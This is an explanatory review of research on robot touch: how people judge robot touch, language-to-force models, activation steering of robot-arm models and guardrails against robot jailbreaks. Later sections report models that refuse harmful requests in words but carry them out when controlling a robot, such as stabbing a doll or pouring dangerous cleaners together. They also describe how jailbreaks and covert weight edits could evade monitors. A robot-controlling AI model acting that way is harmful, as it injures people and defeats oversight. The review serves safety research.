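Readers also judged touch inappropriate more often when the robot did the touching. In both matched groups, 29.3 percent of judgements about a robot touching a person were "inappropriate", compared with about 12 percent for a person touching a robot. With mismatched cultures, the robot-to-person figure rose to 39.5 percent among Belgian readers and 34.6 percent among Chinese readers. The instructions were lenient because readers could answer "appropriate" if the touch would suit any scenario.

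Some of the descriptions are alarming. One model's description of anger in a Belgian setting was a swift slap to the back of the hand, and readers recognised anger in a quick, sharp pinch. Ren and Belpaeme deliberately put few moral or social limits in their prompts, so a designer who added more would get fewer touches like these. But a slap is a reasonable match for anger, and software that takes an emotion from the model and then looks for a matching touch will look for one like it whenever the emotion is anger. A robot therefore needs a list of emotions that it never expresses by touch.

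Such a list wouldn't catch everything. Some readers understood fingertips running lightly from elbow to hand as love and still judged them inappropriate.

### "Gently" as a force command

*Cross-modality Force and Language Embeddings for Natural Human-Robot Communication* (Tejwani, Velazquez et al., 2025) introduces a system that translates between words and force curves. Its opening example is a physiotherapist who tells a patient, "I will lift your leg gently." The patient wonders how gentle that is, and finds out when the physiotherapist starts to lift.

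The data came from ten people gripping the end of a robot arm. In one task, each person read phrases such as "quickly right and down" and moved the arm to match while a sensor recorded the force. In the other, the arm moved with a random force of 0.5 to 15 newtons for one to four seconds, and the person described the motion. The descriptions used 18 direction words and 12 modifiers, including "softly", "lightly" and "harshly".

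The system consists of two small networks, one that compresses a force recording into 16 numbers and one that does the same for a phrase. Training brings the two sets of numbers close together when the phrase and the force match and pushes them apart when they don't. It also trains each network to rebuild its input. To turn a phrase into a force, the system runs the phrase's 16 numbers through the half of the force network that rebuilds forces.

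The network nearly always identified the direction of a push, but it was much less accurate about the manner. When the best version described forces in words, its modifiers, such as "softly", had an average similarity of 0.58 to the correct ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Whole phrases scored 0.78. Since that score is the average of the modifier and direction scores, the direction score must have been about 0.98.

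People differ in strength, so Tejwani and colleagues rescaled the forces to each person's own range. A rescaled value *q* corresponds to this force:

*F* = *F*min + *q* × (*F*max − *F*min)

Suppose one person's pushes run from 1 to 5 newtons and another's from 2 to 20, and both place "softly" a quarter of the way up. "Softly" is then 2 newtons for the first person and 6.5 for the second. Rescaling each person's forces to a common range makes it easier to learn how the words relate to one another, but it removes the information a robot would need to choose a safe force. Tejwani and colleagues note that "gently left" could mean very different forces to different users. Their participants were also pushing a machine, and how hard someone pushes a metal arm is weak evidence of how hard they would like it to push back.

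"Gently" is not among the 12 modifiers. For unfamiliar wording, the system finds the closest phrase in its vocabulary using SBERT, a language model that represents a sentence as 768 numbers. "Softly" would be a sensible match, but it would be based only on the wording, with no information about the body part or the person.

Researchers who program robots to touch people gently don't agree on a force either. *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction* (Howcroft, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 robots that combine speech with touch. In one study, a robot arm gently stroked people's backs through their clothes at about 3 newtons. In another, a similar arm gently stroked forearms at about 1 newton. Both forces may have been right for the place and purpose, but a robot that learned "gently" from the back study would stroke a forearm with about three times the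 force used in the forearm study.

"Gently" can't be a force command by itself. Other software has to supply the permitted range of force for the body part and for the surface that touches it, and the word can then select a force near the bottom of that range. It also helps if the person can correct the robot. *TacTalk*, a GPT-4o system for a racing game, lets players describe and adjust vibrations in conversation, and its developers use it to study how people's vocabularies for touch differ. "Lighter than that" is a much better instruction than "gently" because the robot has a record of the force it just used, but a person who is asleep or unable to speak can't give that instruction.

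### How people touch robots

Designers might hope to learn how hard a robot should press by watching how people touch. In *Mapping Embodied Affective Touch Strategies on a Humanoid Robot*, Ren, Eldardeer and colleagues (2026) recorded people touching iCub, a child-sized robot with touch sensors over much of its body, which never touched them back. The analysis covers 30 participants, who used touch to express eight messages, including anger, comfort, love and gratitude. They first touched the robot wherever they liked, then only on the arm and only on the torso, with the order of those two varied.

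The differences between emotions changed from arm to torso for all six measures of pressure the team analysed, such as the maximum pressure and the size of the area touched, but none of the six measures of movement showed a reliable change like this. People also pressed harder on the arm overall and held on for longer on the torso.

Emotion accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in a typical pressure measure on the arm and 8 percent on the torso. The rest came from other sources, such as differences between people and between attempts. Knowing that someone wanted to express love would therefore help little in predicting how hard they would press.

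These pressures would make poor targets for a robot's own hand. Ren and colleagues think people may have held back on the torso for social reasons or for fear of damaging the robot, but a robot touching a frail person has different reasons to be careful. Strong presses on the arm may also have come close to the sensors' upper limit, which would hide some of the differences between emotions there.

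Comfort varied with how people saw the robot. Those who still described iCub as a stranger afterwards rated their comfort at 39 out of 100 on average, compared with 81 for everyone else. All the participants controlled the touching, and people who think of a robot as a stranger would probably be even less comfortable if it started the contact.

*Scientists show humans can catch fear from a breathing robot* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which people's heart rates rose while they held a robot that imitated rapid, fearful breathing. Heart rates were slower when the robot breathed steadily, but Scientific American reports that this difference was not significant. If other kinds of movement have similar effects, a robot that acted out a user's fear could make it worse, but there is less reason to expect that acting calm would help.

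### How people respond when a robot touches them

Research on robots that touch people is more encouraging, though it comes mostly from short laboratory sessions with scripted speech. Howcroft and colleagues found five studies comparing a robot that only spoke with one that also touched people. In four, touch improved people's impressions of the robot or how close they felt to it.

Two of the studies used almost the same set-up and got different results. In both, a small humanoid called NAO said soothing things during frightening films and put a hand on some viewers' shoulders. The first study, with 39 adults, found no clear benefit from the hand. The second, with 67 adults, found lower heart rates and a greater feeling of intimacy. The researchers blamed the first result on NAO's cold, hard plastic hand. In the second study, everyone had seen the robot and its movements beforehand, which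 may have helped. Either explanation would mean that the same touch can comfort one person and do nothing for another.

*Humanoid Robot Touch May Influence Mood and Emotional Expression* (Nandi, 2026) reports on a later study, accepted by the journal *Scientific Reports*. Thirty people talked about their worries for 20 minutes with RoBoHoN, a small humanoid phone. The robot also stroked the hands of 16 of them with velvet at about 6 centimetres per second, a speed that suits the nerve fibres that respond to caresses.

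Negative moods fell in the group that RoBoHoN touched, but the changes did not differ significantly between the two groups. The fall could have come from talking about a problem for 20 minutes, which both groups did. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of touch, so it is weak evidence either way. It also excluded people with heart conditions and people who have great difficulty identifying their emotions, and a care robot might well meet both.

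Touch can also make people more compliant. According to Scimex's *In these lonely times, the touch of a robot hand could make us feel nice*, people touched by a robot during a conversation reported a better emotional state and were more likely to show interest in a course when the robot urged them to. Most smiled or laughed, and none pulled away. But if touch makes people more willing to go along with a robot, the robot shouldn't treat a lack of resistance as consent to more touching.

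HuggieBot, another robot in the review by Howcroft and colleagues, asks "Can I have a hug, please?" and waits for the person to start the hug. During the hug, it detects rubs, pats and squeezes and responds to them. People liked gentle squeezes and some variety but disliked awkward hand placement. The robot depends on sensors to adapt its behaviour to what the person does.

Only one of the 11 robots in Howcroft and colleagues' review held conversations generated by a language model. That robot, EmoPus, is a soft robot shaped like an octopus that strokes or grasps the user with its tentacles, depending on the emotion it recognises in their voice. It has no touch sensors, so it cannot directly measure how firmly it is holding someone. Its developers have built a prototype but reported no user study. Howcroft and colleagues searched databases on 30 July 2025, so their review omits later robots.

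### Why one "tenderness" value cannot set the pressure

None of these touch systems, the latest of which date from 2026, uses a language model's activations to set how hard a robot presses on a person or how far away it stays. One version of the system by Tejwani and colleagues comes closest, because it converts SBERT's 768-number output into a force curve. The team compared those curves with recorded ones but did not apply the forces to anyone. The claims below about controlling force or distance directly from activations are therefore inferences from studies of other designs.

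A robot might read tenderness from a language model's hidden states as a number between 0 and 1 and convert it into force. If a reading of 0.7 makes it press with 3 newtons, that may be pleasant on the upper back, but the same reading would produce the same force on an eyelid or a throat. Pain thresholds and the amount of force people enjoy differ across the body. If someone likes 2 to 4 newtons on the back and 0.2 to 0.5 on the cheek, no single force suits both places, even if the robot reads tenderness perfectly.

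The iCub results suggest that giving each body part its own multiplier, so that the cheek gets a tenth of the force for the back, would be too simple a fix. Multiplying every pressure by a constant doesn't change the share of the variation that emotion explains. If people's pressures on the torso were just a scaled copy of those on the arm, that share would therefore be the same in both places, but it was about four times as large on the torso. The limits of the sensors may account for some of that gap, and the data come from people touching a robot, but nothing in them supports a simple conversion from one body part to another.

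Even a perfect map of the body would cover only physical safety. The fingertip touch that offended some readers was light enough to fall within any map's limits. Whether a touch is welcome depends on the person's culture, whether they see the robot as a stranger, and what they want at that moment. A tenderness reading measures none of these. It comes from the model's processing of text, so it can stay at 0.7 while the person turns away.

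A designer who still wants emotion to affect touch could let it change the rhythm of a stroke the person has already accepted, while separate software fixes the place, force and top speed. A misread emotion would then make the stroke a little too quick or too slow, but it wouldn't make the hand press harder or move somewhere new. The iCub study offers some support for this design, because people varied their movements with emotion in similar ways on the arm and the torso.

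## Steering a robot arm through its model's activations

In a vision-language-action model (VLA), the same activations help determine where the arm goes, how fast it moves and when the gripper closes. Several groups changed those activations while a real or simulated arm was working and measured how its movements changed. These experiments are the closest available evidence of what could happen if a robot took touch commands from a model's internal state. But the arms only handled objects such as toys, blocks and mugs, so any conclusion about touching people is an inference.

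### Overwriting the neurons for "slow" and "low"

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, published the first method for steering a VLA this way. It uses a part of each layer that contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron has an activation *f* and a fixed list of numbers *w*, known as its value vector. The layer multiplies every value vector by its neuron's activation and adds the total to the hidden state:

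change to the hidden state = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*w*ₘ

A value vector has as many entries as a hidden state, so researchers can score it against the model's vocabulary to find the words it favours. For one neuron in π0-FAST, the VLA on the team's physical robot, the top words included "slow", "slowest" and "calm". The team searched for neurons whose top words contained a keyword such as "low" or "fast" and collected them in a set *S*. While the robot worked, they replaced the activation of every neuron in the set with a fixed number α:

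*f*ᵢ becomes α if neuron *i* is in *S*, and otherwise stays the same.

If a "slow" neuron's activation would have been 2 and α is 10, the layer adds eight extra copies of that neuron's value vector to the hidden state. The instruction and camera images stay the same.

The "slow" and "fast" labels are rough, because the team also searched for "safe" when building the "slow" set and "risk" when building the "fast" set. One neuron in the "fast" set also promotes "tolerably" and "hentai" (pornographic animation). Häon and colleagues warn that a set chosen by its words could mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

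The researchers first tested the method on OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion weights, using ten tasks from LIBERO, a collection of simulated household jobs. On average, the end of the arm moved 27.73 percent farther with the "fast" neurons overwritten than with the "slow" ones. The results varied widely with the number of neurons and the value of α. The largest difference was 148.54 percent. The smallest effect size was slightly negative, which suggests that "fast" sometimes moved the arm a little less than "slow". Because the average compares "fast" with "slow", it doesn't show how much either one changed the arm's normal movement.

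Overwriting "up" neurons in the later half of the model's layers moved the arm about twelve times as far as overwriting them in the earlier half.

The team ran the physical tests on a UR5, an industrial robot arm. They trained one copy of π0-FAST on 75 recordings of the arm carrying a toy penguin at three different heights, and another on 120 recordings of it carrying a toy seal at three different speeds. The instructions in the recordings never mentioned height or speed. The team then overwrote six neurons at a time and compared the results with those from making no intervention, adding keywords to the prompt, and overwriting six random neurons.

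Overwriting the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and overwriting the "slow" neurons produced the shortest steps. The "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference, possibly because the model already treated its normal movement as high and fast. Overwriting random neurons had almost no effect, and adding words to the prompt had less effect than steering.

The height test is stronger evidence than the speed test because the steered arm actually carried the penguin lower. In the speed test, the team calculated what each version of the model would do at every step. Steering the "slow" neurons shortened the commanded movements, but the robot carried out only the unsteered commands, so the arm never slowed.

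### Adjusting the strength by feedback

A fixed α does not respond to what the arm is doing. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Babu, Kotevska and colleagues, 2026) introduces CTRL-STEER, which measures the arm's height or speed at every step and adjusts α accordingly.

Controlling speed requires this kind of feedback because OpenVLA computes each movement from the current camera image and the instruction, with no record of the previous step. An image of a robot hand ten centimetres from someone's shoulder can look the same whether the hand is approaching slowly or quickly. Speed depends on positions at two or more moments, so the model can't compute it in a single run. Steering a neuron that tends to be active during fast movements is therefore not a reliable way to control speed. Models that plan many steps at once can set the spacing between positions,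 but the arm's actual speed still depends on its motors and anything in its way.

CTRL-STEER uses a PID controller, a standard tool in engineering whose initials stand for proportional, integral and derivative. It subtracts the measured value from the target to get an error *e*, then sets the activation of ten movement-related neurons:

α = *K*ₚ × (current error) + *K*ᵢ × (sum of all errors so far) + *K*d × (change in error since the last step)

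or, in symbols, αₜ = *K*ₚ*e*ₜ + *K*ᵢ(*e*₀ + … + *e*ₜ) + *K*d(*e*ₜ − *e*ₜ₋₁)

The proportional term reacts to the present error, the integral term builds up when an error persists, and the derivative term weakens the steering when the error is shrinking quickly. Babu and colleagues set the constants for these terms to 4.0, 0.5 and 1.0, respectively. Suppose the target height is 1 metre and the arm rises from 0.5 to 0.6 metres in the first step. The errors are 0.5 and 0.4, which add up to 0.9, and the change in error is −0.1, so α is 4.0 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 1.0 × (−0.1) = 1.95. The software keeps α between 0 and 20.

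The team trained a second controller by trial and error, rewarding it for greater height or speed and for finishing the task. This controller sets a separate value for each neuron. Each task needs its own training.

The table shows averages across LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

| Steering | Success when steering height (%) | Success when steering speed (%) | Average speed when steering speed (cm/s) |
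|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.37 | 71.37 | 14.2 |
| Fixed, α = 5 | 70.75 | 71.63 | 14.4 |
| Fixed, α = 10 | 71.25 | 57.88 | 14.1 |
| Fixed, α = 20 | 27.37 | 1.8 | 12.3 |
| PID | 71.00 | 72.50 | 14.3 |
| Learned controller | 73.88 | 76.12 | 14.2 |

Doubling α from 10 to 20 cut the success rate from 71 to 27 percent when steering height and from 58 to less than 2 percent when steering speed. A setting that seems harmless in testing can therefore be close to one that makes the task fail. Under strong fixed steering, the arm knocked over nearby objects, dropped things and hit the top of a microwave.

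The learned controller hardly changed the arm's speed, and neither did the PID controller, even though the PID controller's target was 30 centimetres per second. Both avoided disrupting the task largely by steering very little, so the learned controller's success rates are less impressive than they look. Its gain in the height test is also small enough to be due to chance.

Strong fixed steering towards speed made the arm slower on average. But when the arm moved faster than 20 centimetres per second, it exceeded that speed by an average of 4.2 centimetres per second, up from 3.0. It seems to have moved in faster bursts with longer delays between them. Monitoring only average speed would have made the robot look safer.

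Feedback worked better on a second set of simulated tasks, BridgeData V2, where the learned controller raised average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 centimetres per second and success from 40 to 48.9 percent. Fixed steering reached 25.2 centimetres per second, but success fell to 14.9 percent. Feedback can therefore make an arm faster without lowering its success rate, at least in some simulations.

The integral term could be dangerous in a robot that touches people, although nobody has tested this. If someone held the arm back, its speed would stay below the target, and the accumulating error would make the steering stronger the longer the person resisted. Capping the steering strength α at 20 offers little protection, because fixed steering failed most often at that strength.

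### Features that can be read but not controlled

Steering works better when it starts from an accurate reading of the feature to be changed. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) trained simple readouts on the activations of four VLAs and scored each by *R*², the share of the variation it explained, where 1 is perfect. Readouts for the robot's current position scored between 0.81 and 1.00. Readouts for its next movement scored much lower, and they did worse on recordings of real robots than on simulations. A monitor that used such readouts would therefore be less accurate about a hand's next movement than about its current position, although the next movement matters more for preventing unwanted contact.

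The steering method changes the model's activations only when a reading leaves its permitted range. It then adds just enough of the readout's direction to bring the reading back to the limit. This guarantees that the reading is within the range, but not that the robot behaves accordingly.

The new method often worked well on a real arm. Without steering, the robot picked up a mug full of coffee by the handle in 14 percent of trials. Changing the prompt raised this to 46 percent, the method of Häon and colleagues raised it to 38 percent, and the new method raised it to 74 percent. In the other 26 percent, the robot still gripped the rim and put a finger in the coffee. When the robot had to choose a banana rather than a metal fork for a blender, steering raised the rate of safe choices from 52 to 100 percent. The 100 percent figure comes from 50 trials, so the true failure rate could still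 be as high as about 6 percent. Buurmeijer and colleagues say that the method does not guarantee safety and could complement filters on the model's output.

In one simulation by Häon and colleagues, a robot arm had to lift an object by less than 10 centimetres, or by more than 20. Their method, which changes the model's activations, kept the lift below 10 centimetres about 74 percent of the time but never raised the object more than 20. Clipping the commanded movement worked well for both requirements, although the 20-centimetre minimum needed a 4-centimetre margin. When a requirement is a plain number such as a height, limiting the command may work as well as changing the activations, and it is easier to test.

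Reading a feature accurately does not guarantee that this kind of steering will work on it. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, found that a simple readout of π0.5 could estimate, with an *R*² of 0.95, how much of a task remained. They then tried to make the model act as if it were further along by changing that reading in the first layer of its language model. The readings in later layers stayed the same, and the robot's actions did not move ahead. A different intervention might have succeeded.

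The progress readout also barely changed when the instruction named a different object, so a robot could be doing the wrong thing while its progress looked normal. Bhardwaj and colleagues found the readout more useful as a warning signal. If progress stalls compared with the usual time for the task, the robot may be in an unfamiliar situation.

Readings of touch and distance also have limits. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports a readout that was 91.3 percent accurate at detecting whether the gripper was touching its target object, so it would be wrong about once in every eleven readings. The readout still did better than chance when the researchers moved the object to cause an early touch or a slip, but it doesn't measure how hard the gripper is pressing.

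The model represents distances below and above 15 centimetres along almost independent directions, so a readout that works as a hand approaches someone may be of little use in the last few centimetres. The readout for short distances was off by about 1.3 centimetres on average, which could be enough to make the hand press on someone it was meant to stroke.

The same study found a problem with stopping a robot partway through a task. The model seems to infer the stage of a task from the arm's movement. When the researchers froze the arm while it was reaching for an object, the model commanded the gripper to close more often, as if it was time to grasp. If a safety system stopped a care robot's arm near someone's wrist but left the model running, the gripper might close. Nobody has tested this with a person, but the stop should probably block commands to the gripper as well as the arm.

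Researchers are developing stricter tests for readouts. *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts* (2026) separates changes in a physical coordinate from changes in the robot's situation to check what a readout responds to. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines whether activations can predict how a physical quantity will change after a given movement. A robot that touches people would need this kind of prediction, because a reading of the present force can come too late to prevent pain.

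### Replaying another task's activations

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, replaced a model's activations wholesale instead of adjusting a single feature. They recorded the activations during one task, then inserted them step by step while the model was given a different scene and instruction. In simulation, π0.5 followed the recorded task's movements in 99.6 percent of 1,968 episodes. The rates were lower for two other models, at 57.0 percent for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1 percent for the small model SmolVLA.

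The method also worked on a real UR10e arm. The team told the arm to put a soft toy in a bowl but inserted activations recorded during a block-stacking task, and the arm went for the blocks in all 26 trials. In the reverse test, it went for the toy in 18 of 26. It never switched tasks in 49 trials without inserted activations, and it switched once in 48 trials when the team made random changes of the same size to the activations. The physical tests also reused the random numbers from which the model had generated the recorded movements, which may have made the movements easier to copy.

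The robot was repeating a path to a fixed place, largely regardless of what was there. When the team moved the recorded object 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm went to the old location in all 50 trials. It picked up the wrong block if there was one and otherwise closed on air. If someone replayed the activations from a session in which a robot stroked a person's forearm, the hand might go to where the forearm had been, even if the person's face was there now. This is an inference from experiments with blocks and toys, but the result on the real arm makes it plausible.

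Reading the instruction from the activations wouldn't reliably reveal what the robot was about to do. Grant and colleagues could identify the type of prompt with more than 99 percent accuracy, but the prompt often had little effect when the scene made a task obvious. When they told π0.5 not to do a task in simulation, it completed the task in 29 of 30 trials.

### The nearest case involving contact force

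None of these steering experiments controlled how hard a robot pressed, and most VLAs would be poorly suited to controlling force. *TaF-VLA* (2026) calls standard VLAs "force-blind" because ordinary cameras can't measure contact forces and training instructions rarely include phrases such as "make a gentle press". A neuron that favours the word "gentle" may therefore have no reliable connection to force.

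Zhai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Atomic Motion Coordinate for Language-Steerable and Force-Responsive Manipulation*, come closest. They added force sensors to the wrists of a two-armed robot and trained a version of π0.5 to adjust its movements during contact. The model represents each arm's intended movement as a direction in a 512-dimensional space, and this direction influences every layer of the part that generates actions. The direction is based on 13 options: moving either way along three axes, rotating either way around them, or holding still.

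During contact, the model uses the last second of force readings to turn that direction:

*z* = cos θ × *b* + sin θ × *r*

Here *b* is the model's planned direction, *r* is a correction at right angles to it, and *z* is the result. Both *b* and *r* have length one. The angle θ grows with the size of the correction but can't exceed 45 degrees. Each correction starts again from *b*, so small corrections can't add up to reverse the planned direction.

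In 50 trials of each task, the average score rose from 59.0 to 78.5 percent for taking a plug from a drawer and inserting it, and from 71.6 to 75.2 percent for wiping a vase. The two versions of the model differed in their training as well as in their use of force, so Zhai and colleagues also tested a single model, changing only its force data. The error in the hand's position was 21.0 millimetres with the force data switched off, 15.3 with correct data, and 19.4 with data from a different part of the task. They suggest that even mismatched data helps the model identify the current stage of the task. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better timing instead of a better response to contact.

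Force changes the model's activations, which then change the movement, but the model does not choose a safe force. Zhai and colleagues say that their system does not explicitly regulate force or guarantee stable contact. A limit of 45 degrees on an internal direction doesn't translate into a limit in newtons. The scores count completed steps, so a robot could score better while pressing harder. The model also updates its plan only about three times a second. A hand moving at 15 centimetres per second would travel about 5 centimetres between updates, which is too far if someone suddenly flinches. A conventional force controller would still have to manage the contact.

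### How speed or force could change without any change in the text

A manufacturer might strengthen the "slow" and "safe" neurons to make a care robot gentler. The UR5 results suggest that this could shorten the robot's steps. But an arm that moved too slowly while helping someone sit up could leave them without support. Häon and colleagues found that the meaning of a value vector can shift between models, between tasks and over time, so a setting that works for handing over a cup might not work for washing someone's back.

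A faulty update could do similar damage. If the robot stores its steering setting as a list of neuron numbers and a value for α, the same numbers may refer to neurons with different roles after the manufacturer retrains the model. An engineer may also enter 20 for α where the earlier version used 10. Tests that examine only the robot's conversation could miss either mistake, because the robot might still say exactly the same things.

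To steer the robot, an intruder would need access to the running model or its stored weights, which is much harder to get than the chance to type a jailbreak prompt. Someone with that access might be able to command the motors directly, so steering wouldn't necessarily give them more power, but it could be harder to notice. Overwriting a neuron with a constant has the same effect as removing the neuron and permanently adding α × *w* to the layer's output, so an intruder could build the change into the model's files. The robot wouldn't noticeably slow down either, since Buurmeijer and colleagues' method added about 1 percent to the computing time.

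Monitoring activations would not reliably catch such changes, because a large change in movement can leave the overall pattern of activations almost the same, as happened with the reversed instructions in GR00T. Wulff and Cangelosi also tested a quick way to estimate which layers matter most. Its estimates correlated with direct tests at 0.95 in GR00T but only 0.09 in π0.5, so a method that works for choosing which layers to monitor in one model may be almost useless in another.

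A digital signature on the weights and steering settings would reveal unauthorised changes, but not a bad setting that the manufacturer had approved. Force and speed limits enforced outside the model would still apply in either case, although a replayed movement could stay within those limits.

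## Jailbroken robots and the guardrails against them

A jailbreak is an input, usually ordinary text, that gets a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. An attacker can jailbreak a robot without access to its model's weights. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, a survey by Huang, V B and colleagues (2026), describes how several research groups used crafted instructions to make robots run by language models take harmful physical actions. Most of the robots in the survey act on written plans or code rather than on hidden states.

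### What a robot jailbreak has to achieve

A jailbroken robot has to produce commands that its hardware can carry out, while a jailbroken chatbot only has to write something harmful. Huang and colleagues report that chatbot jailbreaks often fail on robots because the resulting plans contain logical errors or call functions that don't exist. This gives robots some accidental protection, but attackers have found ways to check and refine the plans.

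Robots are harder to protect in other respects. The same command can be harmless or dangerous depending on the surroundings. A researcher quoted in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) notes that hot water is fine to pour into a mug but not onto someone's hand. A filter that checks only the words "pour the water" can't distinguish the two. Guardrails also have little time to act. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that a correct intervention can come too late to matter, and that a physical action can't be undone the way a moderator deletes a post.

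### Refusing in words and moving anyway

Some models refuse a request in words and still produce a plan that carries it out. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, measured how much models still refuse when they control a robot. They gave seven leading models five dangerous tasks, with little or no attempt to trick them. One task, stabbing a baby doll, was openly violent. The others sounded mundane but involved hazards such as a can of compressed air on a burner.

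The models refused 73 percent of requests for written instructions. They refused 25 percent when they wrote code for a simulated two-armed robot, and 19 percent when they looked through its cameras and chose the gripper's positions. The team also gave the gripper-controlling models a list of the objects on the table, to test whether they refused less often because they failed to recognise the objects. With the list, the models refused 18 percent of requests.

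The results were similar on a physical robot, where six models refused 18 percent of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every written request but none of its trials on the robot. Three models that instead controlled the joint angles refused more often, in 41 percent of 252 trials.

The transcripts show several kinds of failure. Some models mistook the doll for a bag. In 21 of 22 trials, Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on two cleaning products that are dangerous to mix, but it still tried to pour them together in 18. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes identified the doll correctly and stabbed it anyway. But models didn't always refuse less often when controlling a robot. Both Claude models agreed to every written request for instructions involving the doll, whereas the seven models together refused in 18 of 35 simulated doll trials when they controlled the gripper.

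These percentages are rough because each task had only one wording and each model had few trials per task. For touch, the timing of the refusals may matter more than the percentages. Of 214 safety refusals on the physical robot, only 12 came after the task had started. Sun and colleagues suggest that models check for harm at the start and rarely again. That would be a serious weakness in close contact, where someone may welcome a touch and then want it to stop.

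The models' activations may be part of the explanation. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) studied models that call software tools. In most of the five models tested, offering tools weakened the activation of a "refusal" direction at the moment of decision. Weaker activation predicted unsafe calls in all five. The study concludes that this weakening explains only part of the problem.

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that better refusal training can't prevent harmful actions. They define a harmful action as one that exceeds the authority the user granted, and they argue that the text a model sees doesn't show what the user authorized. They want software outside the model to give each action only the permissions it needs. A robot asked to straighten a pillow would then have permission to touch the pillow but not the person's hair. Their claim about text is too strong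 for a robot that asks "May I?" and hears the answer, but it fits cases where someone withdraws permission by flinching.

### Turning safety rules into logic

A guardrail is a separate check that blocks unsafe requests, plans or actions. Some check the user's request before the model starts planning. Others check the finished plan, or each action just before the robot performs it.

RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, checks plans. A language model that the user's text cannot reach takes general safety rules and a description of the scene, then writes specific rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. An invented rule for a care robot might read:

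G(holding(scissors) → !touch(resident))

G means "at every step", the arrow means "if … then", and the exclamation mark means "not". The robot must therefore never touch the resident while holding scissors.

RoboGuard converts such rules into an automaton, a simple program that tracks which actions are allowed at each step of a plan. Suppose the plan is to walk to the table, pick up the scissors, walk to the bed and touch the resident's arm. The automaton starts in a state where touching is allowed. Picking up the scissors moves it to a state where touching is forbidden, and walking to the bed doesn't change that. The last step breaks the rule, so RoboGuard rejects the plan. If the robot put the scissors down before touching the resident, the automaton would return to its starting state and RoboGuard would allow the touch.

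According to Huang and colleagues, RoboGuard reduced the execution of unsafe plans from over 90 percent to under 2.5 percent in its developers' tests. The automaton applies each rule exactly as written, so its protection depends on the language model writing the rule correctly. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, traced every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard in their experiments to a faulty rule. In one case, the instruction would have left an oven running with its door open. RoboGuard's language model wrote the rule G(!switchoff(oven)), which forbids turning the oven off.

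### Removing only the harmful part

Most guardrails accept or reject an instruction as a whole. RuleGraph, an October 2026 planner also by Taheri and colleagues, tries to drop the harmful part and carry out the rest. Before it receives the instruction, it turns six general principles, such as never physically harming anyone, into specific rules for the scene. It then splits the instruction into parts, evaluates each in the context of the others, and sets a goal that includes only the legitimate ones.

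RuleGraph makes a separate plan for each relevant rule. A simulator checks that the plan is physically possible, and a language model checks whether it follows the rule. The language model isn't given the planner's explanation, so a persuasive explanation can't affect the result. If the plan fails, the planner revises it, up to seven times. RuleGraph then combines the plans in pairs, checking each combined plan against both sets of rules, until one plan satisfies all the rules. With eight rules, this takes three rounds.

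On 70 purely harmful instructions, attacks succeeded 5.71 percent of the time against RoboGuard and never against RuleGraph. The team also wrote 97 longer instructions, most of which hid one harmful task among legitimate ones. On these, attacks succeeded 9.28 percent of the time against RoboGuard and never against RuleGraph. RuleGraph handled 83.51 percent of the longer instructions correctly, and RoboGuard handled 16.49 percent. When attackers could see each guardrail's internal decisions on the 70 harmful instructions, their success rate rose to 10 percent against RoboGuard but stayed at zero against RuleGraph.

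RuleGraph also completed all 40 entirely safe instructions. Because the samples are small, the true failure rate could still be about 3 percent despite no failures in 97 attacks, and the true rate of false refusals could be about 7 percent despite none in the test. The 97 instructions also favour RuleGraph, because the team designed them to expose the weakness of all-or-nothing checks. Avoiding all-or-nothing refusals is still a good aim for care robots, since refusing a whole instruction can leave someone without help they need.

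### Six guardrails under the same attacks

In October 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues published a broader comparison, *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*. They tested six guardrails in turn on the same simulated household robot, whose planner was either GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.2. They used five kinds of jailbreak to disguise 300 unsafe instructions, which covered risks such as fire, electric shock and poisoning, and also included 300 safe instructions.

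The table shows averages across the five jailbreaks with GPT-4o as the planner. All the guardrails in it worked from text alone.

| Guardrail | What it inspects | Attacks it never interrupted (%) | Attacks that ended in harm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 48 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Request | 40 | 20 |
| EMBGuard | Request | 33 | 20 |
| MADRA | Request | 22 | 13 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Plan | 44 | 21 |
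| EMBGuard | Plan | 38 | 20 |
| RoboGuard | Plan | 82 | 24 |
| AgentSpec | Each action | 80 | 36 |
| RoboSafe | Each action | 7 | 6 |

RoboSafe interrupted 93 percent of attacks, but it also blocked 91 percent of safe instructions, so it barely distinguished between them. The robot completed only 11 percent of safe tasks with RoboSafe, compared with 65 percent without a guardrail. Llama Guard's check on requests was much more selective, stopping 60 percent of attacks and only 2.7 percent of safe instructions. It came first in the benchmark's overall ranking, but that ranking gives speed the same weight as preventing harm. A guardrail that misses four attacks in ten would be a poor sole defence for a robot that touches people.

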